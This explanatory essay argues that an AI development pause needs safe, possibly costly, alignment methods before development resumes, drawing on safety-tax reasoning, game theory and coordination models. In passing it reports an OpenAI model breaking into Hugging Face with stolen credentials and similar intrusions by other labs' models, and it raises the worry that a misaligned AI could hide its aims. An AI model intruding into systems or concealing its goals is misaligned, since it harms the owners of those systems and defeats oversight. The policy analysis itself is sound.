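# Why an AI development pause still requires safe methods to end it

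## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An AI development pause, or moratorium, is a halt to building AI systems beyond some level of capability. Developers can agree on one, a government can order one, or a single company can impose one on itself. Most people who call for a pause want time to learn how to build stronger systems safely, or to set up institutions able to supervise them. According to one argument, development can resume safely only if somebody has found a safe way to build the stronger systems by the end of the pause, even an expensive one, and the coordination behind the pause could also get developers to bear the expense.

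Most of these proposals respond to the danger of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The worry is mainly about systems that do not exist yet, especially superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, treats it as realistic that such systems could kill or disempower the whole human species because their builders had too little time to make them safe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the risk may grow once AI systems can build their own successors. Events so far fall well short of full loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.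 But Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI could still halt its own training. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the case beside intrusions by models from Google, Meta and Anthropic. People who find full loss of control far-fetched will see little reason to pause because of it, and Carlsmith sets that objection aside without answering it.

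### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and signed by more than 31,000 people. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a developer produces a new model from data, and it takes a lot of computing power. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", while policymakers built up regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power,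 liability rules and public funding for safety research.

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff explained that the six-month pause they proposed would not ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Researchers could have continued studying existing models. Since there was no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", the staff suggested limiting the computation used in a training run. They conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would direct political will towards it.

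Safety research is the hardest activity to classify as allowed or banned under a pause. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow for the harder versions of the safety problem, and wants AI systems to do much of the work. A pause that allowed this would have to leave researchers with fairly capable models and a lot of computing power to run them, both of which could also help someone build stronger models. He therefore wants the rules to allow safety research and harmless applications, and to include a way to approve the next step in development once developers can show that it is safe enough. Resuming development means giving this approval, whether to everyone at once or in licensed steps.

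Proposals have changed considerably since 2023. The six months passed without the halt the signatories wanted. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers pause together whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, which would replace one long halt with a series of triggered ones. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence, with stated conditions for lifting it. Companies were less supportive. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy early in 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Fortune (2026) recalled. Yet in July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development should that become necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.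 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, people outside the industry made blunter demands. Sanders (2026), a US senator, argued for a pause in *Pause AI Development NOW*, and Miotti (2026) called for an outright ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. By the end of November both OpenAI and Anthropic had held back some training, although Amodei, who wanted a slower pace, still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

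### The safety tax

A safe method here means a way of designing, training or running an advanced AI system that keeps the risk of catastrophe low enough to justify building it. Such a method may require more resources than the unsafe way of getting the same capability. The difference is called the safety tax, or alignment tax ("alignment" is the work of making a system behave as people intend), and it need not be money. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a discussion forum, also counts extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to build the unsafe version. At the other, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness, so people must choose between an unsafe system and none. According to the entry, reality probably falls somewhere in between.

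Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get developers to pay it, either by persuading them individually or, according to the EA Forum entry on the subject, by helping groups coordinate to pay it together. The other is to reduce it through research, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm suited to alignment or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

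A developer will use a safe method if its tax, *t*, is no greater than the largest tax the developer is willing to bear, *w*. Coordination raises *w*, and research lowers *t*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe method adds ten months to developing a model, and that a company's nearest rival is three months behind. The company will bear a delay of perhaps three months, so it builds the unsafe version. A rule that binds both companies to the safe method could raise *w* to a year, because neither would lose its place by complying. Or researchers could cut the delay to two months, and the company would use the safe method without a rule.

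A costly method is one whose tax is too high for competing developers to adopt it without agreement or compulsion. A competitive method has a tax low enough that they would adopt it even while racing. In road haulage, a firm that gives its drivers proper rest loses contracts to rivals that deliver sooner by driving through the night, so firms need a legal limit on driving hours that binds them all. They would adopt a better tyre that also saves fuel without a law. Whether a method is costly also depends on the race, because developers with a longer lead or a more patient market might be able to bear the same delay.

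Anthropic's waiting periods show that an AI company may accept a short delay alone but want its competitors to accept a longer one too. In November 2026 the company announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable, as Business Standard reported. It adopted that wait on its own, but for a wait of 60 to 90 days Amodei asked Congress for a rule covering all developers, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He had also called a six-week delay in training "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A waiting period is not a safe method, and nobody has shown how much risk this one removes, but the delay burdens a company in the same way a safety tax does.

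Game theory can help explain why a developer would refuse to slow down alone, even when its own survival is at stake. Carlsmith gives a simple model with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival does, the chance is 60%, and the rival controls the world if humanity survives. When the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too. Now suppose that if neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction falls to 10%. Rushing against a patient rival would then add 40 percentage points of risk, and you may well prefer to wait. This is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Coordination in a stag hunt is mostly a matter of assuring each side that the other will cooperate, which is easier than overcoming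 a constant temptation to cheat. But Carlsmith adds that a government that does not believe in the risk would rush anyway.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. A pause changes when developers build dangerous systems, not whether those systems are dangerous.
2. The pause will end.
3. If no safe method exists by then, the original danger returns.
4. Developers can adopt a method too costly for a race if the coordination behind the pause also pays for that method.
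5. So a pause and work on costly methods raise each other's value.

Some people who reject a pause still support step 1. Amodei says that slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Step 2 is a forecast. Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a halt for several decades, because many actors could build the systems, new political leaders could withdraw their country, and inspectors would struggle to verify that nobody is doing research on algorithms. Step 3 assumes that the world will otherwise be much the same at the end of the pause as at the start. It could instead be better prepared, if institutions have improved, or worse prepared, if unused progress has piled up and then reaches a society that has had no chance to adapt to it.

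Step 4 seems the most open to objection, because it is in tension with step 2. If a pause ends because the agreement behind it has collapsed, no agreement remains to make anyone use a method that takes more time and resources. The argument therefore works only if coordination outlasts the halt, with the ban on development replaced by a rule that allows it only by the safer method. The second rule may be easier to keep, since developers who follow it still get the capability they want, though later and with more resources, whereas a halt gives them nothing. Carlsmith favours a design of this kind, with standards that apply afresh at each new level of capability, and warns against picturing a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged.

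In step 5, the conclusion that safe methods and coordination "raise each other's value" means that they are complements in the economist's sense, like a lock and its key. Let *m* be the chance that researchers find a safe but uncompetitive method in time, and *c* the chance that coordination lasts long enough for developers to adopt it. If the two are independent, the chance of resuming safely by this route is *m* × *c*. Raising *m* from 30% to 40% then adds one percentage point to that chance when *c* is 10%, and five points when *c* is 50%. Likewise, raising *c* adds more when *m* is higher. This doesn't apply to a competitive method, which developers would adopt even if *c* were zero, so the argument matters more the likelier it is that the first safe methods will be uncompetitive.

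Three rival views part from the argument at one step or another:

- **Coordination and safe methods replace each other.** This view denies step 2 where it expects coordination strong enough to last, and leaves step 4 with nothing to do where it expects safe methods cheap enough to spread without it.
- **The pause should end another way**, for instance after people have enhanced human intelligence. This view denies step 3: what must exist at the end is researchers able to solve the problem, not yet a solution.
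- **The pause should never end.** This view denies step 2, and holds that governments can keep a prohibition in force for good.

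## The view that coordination and safe methods replace each other

Some people think coordination and safe methods are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable, as owning a car makes a bus pass less valuable. When a writer on LessWrong argued that humanity needed both, a commenter replied that either a technical solution or competent global governance "would mostly suffice". Governments that could stop everyone from building dangerous AI would not need a way to build it safely. And if researchers found a safe method that developers wanted to use anyway, governments would have little left to enforce.

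This leaves costly methods with almost nothing to do, since a world with enough coordination to adopt them could have stopped development instead.

### The case for competitive methods

In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano argues for cutting the safety tax to almost nothing. He wants alignment techniques to be secure, scalable and competitive. With a secure technique, the AI never responds to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people. A scalable technique works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. A competitive technique produces an aligned system as efficient and capable as the best one anybody could build by any means. A developer using it would not need extra engineering for each application or much more data and computing power, and could still choose freely among ways of building AI.

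Christiano's test of success is that the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. If alignment took the square root of a project's total budget, for example, a project with 100 units would spend 10 on alignment, or 10%, and a project with 10,000 units would spend 100, or 1%. A technique that always took 10% would fail the test, although many developers might put up with it, so the test is stricter than competition alone requires.

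He gives two reasons for it. First, a developer cannot adopt an uncompetitive technique unilaterally, because by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems. Regulation might prevent this, but he thinks such rules are hard enough to enforce within one country, and a country that held back its own industry could fall behind a less careful one. So anybody with an uncompetitive technique also needs global coordination. Second, researchers can tell fairly easily whether a technique is plausibly competitive, but if it isn't, they can hardly tell how much efficiency it will lose, and they may persuade themselves that the loss will be small.

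People infer from the first reason that uncompetitive methods help only in worlds that have already coordinated, whereas competitive ones would help in any world. Charbel-Raphael had a similar worry when he looked back at a plan by the researcher known as Davidad, which relies on formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. He found that international coordination was an even bigger bottleneck than he had thought, and he saw the same problem in all the other plans.

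Christiano himself draws a less sharp line. He expects society to be able and willing to accept some alignment tax, and says that a higher tax makes coordination harder. If he is right, a method with a modest tax needs only modest coordination, so a researcher who cuts a tax from 50% to 20% makes agreement more likely, even though the method still isn't competitive.

Developers may also want alignment for their own reasons. According to *Want to win the AGI race?*, before people let anyone deploy an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), they will often need to be quite confident that it won't destroy the world. Being unable to align the system may then be what holds a developer back, so even a company that cares only about winning should invest much more in alignment.

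*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) goes further and disputes that constraints on a system usually make it less valuable. After its initial training on text, a language model is nearly useless for most commercial tasks until developers train it to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters prefer. This training greatly narrows what the model can write, and that narrowing makes it worth paying for. The essay accepts that developers may refuse a method that carries an alignment tax, or lose to rivals who do without it, but argues that people apply this reasoning too broadly.

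The example makes a competitive method look easier to find, but it concerns faults that customers can see, such as a chatbot's rambling. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project published a plan for a slowdown called Plan A, worries about faults that customers can't see. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he says that a very capable AI with the wrong aims might hide them until it no longer needed to. Buyers would not pay extra to remove a fault they couldn't detect. Kokotajlo also doubts that the tax can fall to zero. He says that nobody can make a safe car while spending nothing on seat belts and airbags, and he thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

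### Why a competitive method might not be enough

Even if researchers do find a competitive method, the need for global coordination may return. Christiano (2016) writes in *Handling destructive technology* that, as far as this need goes, solving the problem of controlling AI is just "delaying the inevitable", because some later technology will be just as destructive and also require coordination. He still thinks the work is valuable.

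Suppose, using invented figures, that the world has a 10% chance of coordinating before dangerous AI arrives and, if it survives that long, a 60% chance of doing so before the next such technology. Without a safe method, only the 10% of worlds that coordinate early survive. With a perfect competitive method, every world gets past AI and 60% also get past the next danger, so the method adds 50 percentage points to the chance of survival. It would add 90 if there were no later danger. The method is still very valuable, but mostly because it gives people more time to coordinate.

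A safe method also produces AI that does what its owners want, and they may want the wrong things. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that developers will align the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because this looks easier than giving them good values and partly because the people in charge of such projects like power. It also predicts that the first AGI probably won't perform a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. Several groups could then have very powerful, obedient AI, and something would still have to restrain those groups. The LessWrong commenter mostly trusted researchers at the big labs to aim such systems at the common good. Someone replied that this meant relying on a lead researcher to turn down nearly infinite power.

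A safe method that is almost competitive may still leave firms racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) sets out a formal model of profit-maximising firms, in which a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, slower than the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. Firms in the model can restrain themselves without a government. The leading firm runs ahead of the threshold by a chosen distance, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. But racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by being the only one to stop, even when safety advances almost as fast as development can. Firms therefore still have to settle on restraint together. The model doesn't cover the case in which safety keeps up completely, as it would with a fully competitive method, so its results count against relying on almost competitive methods but not against Christiano's goal.

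### The case for agreeing not to build

The other half of the view is that governments able to make everyone use an expensive safe method could presumably also forbid the systems altogether. If the method tripled the computing power needed for a given capability, governments would have to get rival companies and rival states to accept the expense, catch those who secretly used the cheaper way, and keep this up for as long as the cheaper way remained dangerous. The LessWrong commenter thought that competent global governance could hold off AGI indefinitely and would solve many other problems too. In such a world, an expensive method might bring the benefits of advanced AI sooner, but people would not need it to survive.

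A ban might even be easier to agree on than a shared safe method. *We're all in this together* argues that everybody could cooperate on banning AGI, because almost nobody would gain if everyone died, and could look for more controllable routes to greater intelligence, such as enhancing human cognition. It expresses doubt that people could cooperate on building an AGI that would bring about a utopia. The designers of an aligned system may not intend what is best for humanity. States that agreed to share a safe method would therefore still have to settle whose intentions the system should follow, which a ban would not require.

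A ban may also be easier to verify than a requirement to use safe methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by someone who helped write the AI Futures Project's plan, describes a crude slowdown in which officials impose harsh limits on computing power because they cannot tell safety research from capabilities research. Such officials could not check whether a developer was using an approved method either, but they might still be able to count chips.

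All this assumes that a coalition able to enforce either a ban or the use of a burdensome safe method can also enforce the other. But the two agreements are hard to enforce in different ways. Requiring the method takes closer inspection, while a ban takes more patience because it gives developers nothing in return. A coalition with good inspectors but little patience might be able to enforce the method for longer than a ban, in which case the method would achieve something the ban could not. The claim that governance is enough is strongest if a ban can be permanent, which is itself disputed.

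### What a costly method adds

Safety researchers have limited time and their funders have limited money, so both must choose which kind of method to look for. A short calculation seems to rule out costly ones.

Suppose the world has a 10% chance of coordinating, and that coordination alone would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. Now give researchers a perfect costly method, which removes all the remaining risk wherever developers use it. They use it only if the world coordinates. So in one case out of ten it raises the chance of survival from 90% to 100%, and in the other nine it changes nothing. The overall gain is

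10% × (100% − 90%) = 1 percentage point.

On these figures, a costly method could add at most one point. One that removed only half the remaining risk would add half a point.

The 10% limits the gain to ten percentage points, and the 90% cuts it to one. The result depends mainly on the 90%, because if coordination alone nearly guarantees survival, a costly method has little danger left to remove. People who think that a pause and costly methods need each other reject the 90% figure because they expect coordination to eventually break down while the danger remains.

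*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* contains estimates that differ sharply from those above. The author gives a 95% chance of a "great future" if the world carries out a ten-year slowdown well, with a lot of safety research and with developers paying safety taxes where necessary. The chance falls to 50% for a crude ten-year slowdown that merely limits computing power, and to 20% for no slowdown. A great future is a higher bar than survival, so the 50% doesn't directly contradict the 90% above. The good slowdown also differs from the crude one in several ways, including the use of AI systems to help with the research, so a costly method doesn't account for the whole 45-point difference. These estimates are also one person's guesses. But if even half of the difference comes from safety taxes, a costly method is worth more than 20 points to a world that has coordinated, compared with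 ten in the calculation above.

One reason for the lower figure is that agreements fail. One of the plan's co-authors estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or significantly degrading within its first ten years. Suppose the chance of survival is 90% if the slowdown holds and falls back to 20% if it fails. The overall chance is then 55%. You could therefore accept that lasting coordination is nearly enough but think that the coordination people are likely to achieve is not.

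The 10% is also open to dispute, though it matches what some supporters of a slowdown believe. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who proposed Plan A put the chance of that plan or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo expects roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions whether coordination is as hard as people suppose, noting that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith wants people to start "building the brakes" now, so that they can slow down if they need to. Success would make coordination more likely, which would make costly methods more valuable.

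The calculation also assumes that the method doesn't affect the chance of coordination. Governments might agree more readily to a slowdown if they could see a safe way to end it. Suppose that the chance of survival without coordination is 20%, and that a perfect costly method raises the chance of coordination from 10% to 15%. The overall chance of survival then rises from 27% to 32%, a gain of five points instead of one.

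### Less urgent or useless

The conclusion that uncompetitive safety methods are useless is true only if coordinated worlds are nearly safe without them. The weaker conclusion, that competitive methods deserve priority, holds under a much wider range of assumptions. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, from a perfect method of each kind, again assuming that a world without coordination has a 20% chance of survival.

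| Chance of coordination | Survival with coordination alone | Gain from a costly method | Gain from a competitive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1 | 73 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 77 |
| 50% | 90% | 5 | 45 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 65 |

The competitive method adds more in every row, but it is probably much harder to find. With the figures in the top row, researchers should look for an uncompetitive method only if they are more than 73 times as likely to find it as a competitive one. If both chances are 50%, being about three times as likely is enough. So someone who is pessimistic about governments has good reason to put competitive methods first, while someone who expects an agreement, but not a lasting one, could reasonably put uncompetitive methods first.

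Researchers also can't always tell which kind they are working on. If the burden of an uncompetitive technique is as hard to predict as Christiano says, a method that looks too demanding today may turn out to be practical. A demanding project can also lead to a simpler one. Charbel-Raphael thinks that Davidad's plan might survive in a reduced form that relies on ordinary software engineering instead of formal verification. Christiano warns, however, that a technique that isn't scalable needs continual new research to keep up with more powerful systems, and this could make a method that is practical now uncompetitive later.

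Prioritizing methods that need few resources risks settling for one that isn't safe enough. The speaker in *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, a talk about how developers might align their systems, later admitted losing sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover is. Plans like those in the talk probably could not meet the safety standards researcher Beth Barnes was working on for AI labs. A plan that leaves so much danger may be worth having during a race, when the alternative is worse, but it would be a poor reason to end a pause.

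Christiano accepts that a secure, competitive and scalable technique may be impossible. If so, he wants researchers to identify exactly what prevents it, so that people can prepare institutions to cope with the limits of available techniques. Those institutions would have to get developers to use a less competitive method or go without the systems.

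## The view that a pause and costly safe methods need each other

If a pause is going to end, people need to know beforehand what they want from it. Restraint gains time, and in an appendix to his essay Carlsmith asks "time for what?" His main answer is safety research, including research done by AI systems. Governments could also use the time to prepare for advanced AI in other ways, to make the pause harder to break, or to improve their decision-making before choosing whether to build superintelligence at all. But Carlsmith thinks that never building it would be a serious mistake, and that the option won't be available because real efforts at restraint will be too imperfect. If restraint will eventually end, someone has to use the time to make AI systems safer.

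### What a pause does for safety research

In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith describes the problem with a simple model. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. To avoid disaster, the developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range and reduces the resources needed to reach a given level of capability safely. Risk evaluation helps the developer see where the range ends, and restraint stops it from going further.

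He compares this to exploring a dark cave where slime covers some surfaces and gives off poison gas if anything touches it. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight to find it. The lamp is safety progress, the flashlight is risk evaluation, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime has melted. Explorers who stand still without a lamp will face the same slime when they move again, and those who have a lamp but can't stand still will walk into the slime before it melts.

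*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar model to argue that racing undermines the research meant to make the race safe. AI systems at each level of capability can help with safety research, but only until stronger ones replace them. If developers go twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation. The stronger replacements can work on safety too, so the total research wouldn't necessarily halve, but researchers would be relying on systems they'd had less time to make safe.

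A formal model by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes it easier to see why the time has to go into research. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At any moment the danger of a catastrophe, per month, is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × *e*^(−*S*)

where *F* is the capability of the best system and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a system of that capability in use. The term with *k*(*F*) is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet.

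A pause stops progress, so it removes the danger from training while it lasts. But developers still have to go through the same levels of capability afterwards, and unless *S* has grown, each step is as dangerous as it would have been without the pause. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

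That 36% is an assumption about how well research works. Gan chose the rate of learning to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of safety checks could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that waiting helps, since its safety threshold rises at a constant rate whatever the firms do. Both models help explain what a pause is for, but neither is evidence that research during a pause would succeed.

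### Checks at every level of capability

Carlsmith compares the repeated checks he favours to a responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. At any time, developers would need a method good enough for the next stage, which may be much easier to find than one that works for superintelligence.

He thinks this could work within one country much as aviation safety does. A company would give an independent regulator a safety case, a structured argument that its next system is safe enough. The regulator would approve or reject it, and companies would keep their trade secrets and continue to compete. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft this way without building any.

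Verification is much harder between rival states. Carlsmith imagines the United States submitting a safety case to an international body with some Chinese staff. The evaluators might need a lot of sensitive information about how the system works, and American officials would assume that it would leak. Leaked methods could also speed up secret projects, which would shorten the pause. The countries could share everything openly, but then the leading country would give up its lead in algorithms, and Carlsmith expects national security officials to find that very hard to accept. He mentions AI-assisted verification and more neutral evaluators as possible solutions, but doesn't claim that either would work. So even if a costly safe method exists and every government is willing to use it, they may be unable to prove to each other that they are doing so.

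Repeated checks also give coordination more chances to fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are four stages between today's systems and superintelligence, with a 90% chance at each stage that everybody waits for approval. If the stages are independent, the chance that everybody waits at all four is about 66%. Carlsmith would let the standards change if unapproved projects were catching up. This would make a reckless project less likely to overtake the careful ones, but it also means that riskier systems would be approved if some projects evaded the agreement.

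A plain halt would avoid some of these difficulties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a long one, on the grounds that alignment is probably difficult and that it is hard to be confident in any solution. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt restraint without a serious plan for approving further development, though he admits this isn't obvious, since "just shut it all down" is simpler. He also accepts that a plain halt could be worth having if further progress is dangerous enough. But even the proposed agreement would only postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed proper safeguards, so ending the halt would still require a safe method.

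### How safety research could prolong a pause

Research may also help keep the pause going. Gan models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop advancing and monitor each other for cheating. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumed development would need to reach the frozen frontier. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months, although the gap in capability is the same.

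This leaves the other country less time to respond, so the two need more monitoring to deter cheating. Gan counts an agreement as supportable while the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In his main example, the agreement is supportable until month 18.9. If both countries also do matching amounts of safety research and can verify this, cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, and the agreement remains supportable until month 25.5.

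The research adds 6.6 months to the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring adds 12.9 months, about twice as much, so someone who only wanted a longer pause might do better to work on monitoring. Both additions are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, and they depend on assumed national payoffs. But the example shows how a pause can give researchers more time while their work gives both countries more reason to keep to the pause.

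Technical work can also help make the case for restraint, as Carlsmith mentions in a footnote. A government is more likely to agree to a pause if researchers can show it what goes wrong without one.

### A comparison of four outcomes

A pause and a costly safe method are complements if using both raises the chance of a good outcome by more than the sum of their separate gains. In an invented example, the chance is 10% with neither. A pause alone raises it to 15%, because institutions improve a little before the danger returns. A costly method alone raises it to 12%, because few developers use it while they are racing. Using both raises it to 60%, because the coordination behind the pause also gets developers to adopt the method.

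The method adds two percentage points without a pause and 45 points with one. The difference between those gains measures how much the pause raises the value of the method:

both − pause only − method only + neither = 60 − 15 − 12 + 10 = +43.

You get the same answer by asking how much the method raises the value of the pause. The pause adds five points without the method and 48 with it, a difference of 43. The two are complements if this difference is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If it is zero, having one doesn't change the value of the other.

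The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions. In the second row, the pause is a ban that can last forever. In the third, developers would adopt the method even while racing. In the last, all coordination collapses when the pause ends.

| Situation | Neither | Pause only | Method only | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause ends, costly method | 10% | 15% | 12% | 60% | +43 |
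| Ban lasts for ever, costly method | 10% | 70% | 12% | 71% | −1 |
| Pause ends, competitive method | 10% | 15% | 70% | 75% | 0 |
| Coordination collapses, costly method | 10% | 15% | 12% | 17% | 0 |

With a permanent ban, most of the danger never returns, so the method adds only one point, compared with two in a race. That difference of −1 is too small to mean much when the figures are invented, but almost all of the 43 points have gone. With a competitive method, the pause is worth five points whether or not the method exists, because developers don't need an agreement to adopt it. If coordination collapses, the race starts again and the method is worth the same two points as before. The claim that a pause and a safe method need each other therefore depends on the pause ending, the method being costly, and some coordination surviving the end of the pause.

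But the table treats the method as something that people either have or don't have, and leaves out how they get it. A pause could also make it more likely that they find one. Suppose that a research programme has a 20% chance of finding a safe method in time during a race, and a 50% chance if there is a pause. Using the figures in the first row, research without a pause then gives a 10.4% chance of a good outcome, and research with a pause gives 37.5%. The result of the test is

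37.5 − 15 − 10.4 + 10 = +22.1.

If the programme is looking for a competitive method instead, the figures from the third row give 22% without a pause and 45% with one, and the result is +18. So a pause and *research* can be complements even when the method is competitive, because researchers may need the pause to find it, although developers won't need an agreement to use it. A costly method requires coordination both to find it and to use it.

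The extra value disappears if a pause doesn't make success more likely. If the chance of finding a competitive method is 20% with or without a pause, the result is zero again. A pause that bans the experiments researchers need could even lower the chance below what it would have been during a race. So could a company that stops training new models without planning what its researchers will do next. One participant in a forum discussion about such a company wanted it to devote more than 10% of its effort to safety as it approached a pause, and more than half of its computing power once the pause began. They thought going straight from 2% to 50% would be chaotic and waste a lot of work.

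### Whether to give up technical work

Some people who want a pause think researchers should stop trying to align AI systems and put nearly all their effort into getting a ban. The best-known version of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think humanity isn't yet capable of solving alignment, and would rather use the time a ban would provide to make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith sees this view as a significant strain in the debate, though he doesn't claim it is especially common among supporters of restraint. He also notes that Yudkowsky has supported some technical research elsewhere.

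Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to bet everything on an international ban, because technical work could make a meaningful difference in many realistic scenarios, with or without substantial restraint. Researchers may make AI systems safe enough to help with the next stage of the work even if governments manage only a short pause, and may still reduce the danger if there is no pause. He concedes that anyone highly confident that only a ban lasting several decades can save humanity has more reason to concentrate on the ban.

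The invented figures above show how confident that person would have to be. With a ban that lasts for ever, a costly method adds one point, and with a pause that ends, it adds 45. Someone who gives the ban an 80% chance of lasting for ever should therefore expect the method to add

80% × 1 + 20% × 45 = 9.8 points.

Even at 95% confidence in a permanent ban, technical work adds more than three points. So confidence in a ban is a weak reason to abandon technical work unless that confidence is close to certainty.

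Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reason, which is that they don't expect the work to succeed. If the chance that researchers find a costly method in time is only 2%, the 9.8 points shrink to about 0.2, and it makes sense to spend the money on campaigning for a ban. But if they are right to be so pessimistic, a pause will most likely end with no safe method to use, unless the pause itself greatly improves the odds.

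Carlsmith also objects to the opposite mistake. If opponents of restraint accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down considerably, he says, their position amounts to planning to die in those scenarios. They can avoid this conclusion by denying that any such scenarios are realistic. Even an excellent research programme may need another two years, and its supporters would then need a way to get them.

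### Willingness to pay and something to pay for

During a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, one participant noticed that people who wanted to reduce the risk seemed to be talking about two different kinds of coordination. The participant had spoken to about five people in or near government, who mostly thought the task was to get the alignment tax paid. That meant ensuring that every big lab put some time, money and effort into safety and that none skimped to get ahead. This assumes that a safe method already exists for labs to put those resources into, or that researchers are somewhat on track to find one.

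Technical researchers, and policy researchers at organisations close to them, were not at all confident that any feasible amount of time, money or effort would produce safe AGI on the path development was taking. They wanted much more drastic action, such as a global agreement to slow or stop development while researchers tried to work out what to do. The participant worried that the plans were at odds, but called the contrast an oversimplification. Five conversations are also very little evidence about what governments think.

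The two plans could also be stages of one plan. Governments would first stop development because there are no safe methods to pay for yet, and later make developers pay for whatever methods researchers had found. A government that has prepared only for the later stage will have rules about spending on safety, but developers will have nothing useful to spend the money on.

Some technical researchers have since become more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If they are right, researchers are most of the way to a safe method, and the people in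 government were worrying about the right thing. But the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved and that many more will soon arise.

Let *t* be the safety tax and *w* the largest tax that developers will bear. Developers adopt a safe method if *t* ≤ *w*. The people near government wanted to raise *w*, but the technical researchers doubted that any safe method existed. Without one, *t* is in effect infinite, and no value of *w* is high enough.

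*How hard a problem is alignment* gives examples from both ends of the scale of difficulty. If alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, the world can afford it. If alignment is impossible, the only rational course, according to the essay, is to enforce a pause before anybody builds AGI or superintelligence. No safe method could end such a pause, so it would have to last for ever or end in some other way.

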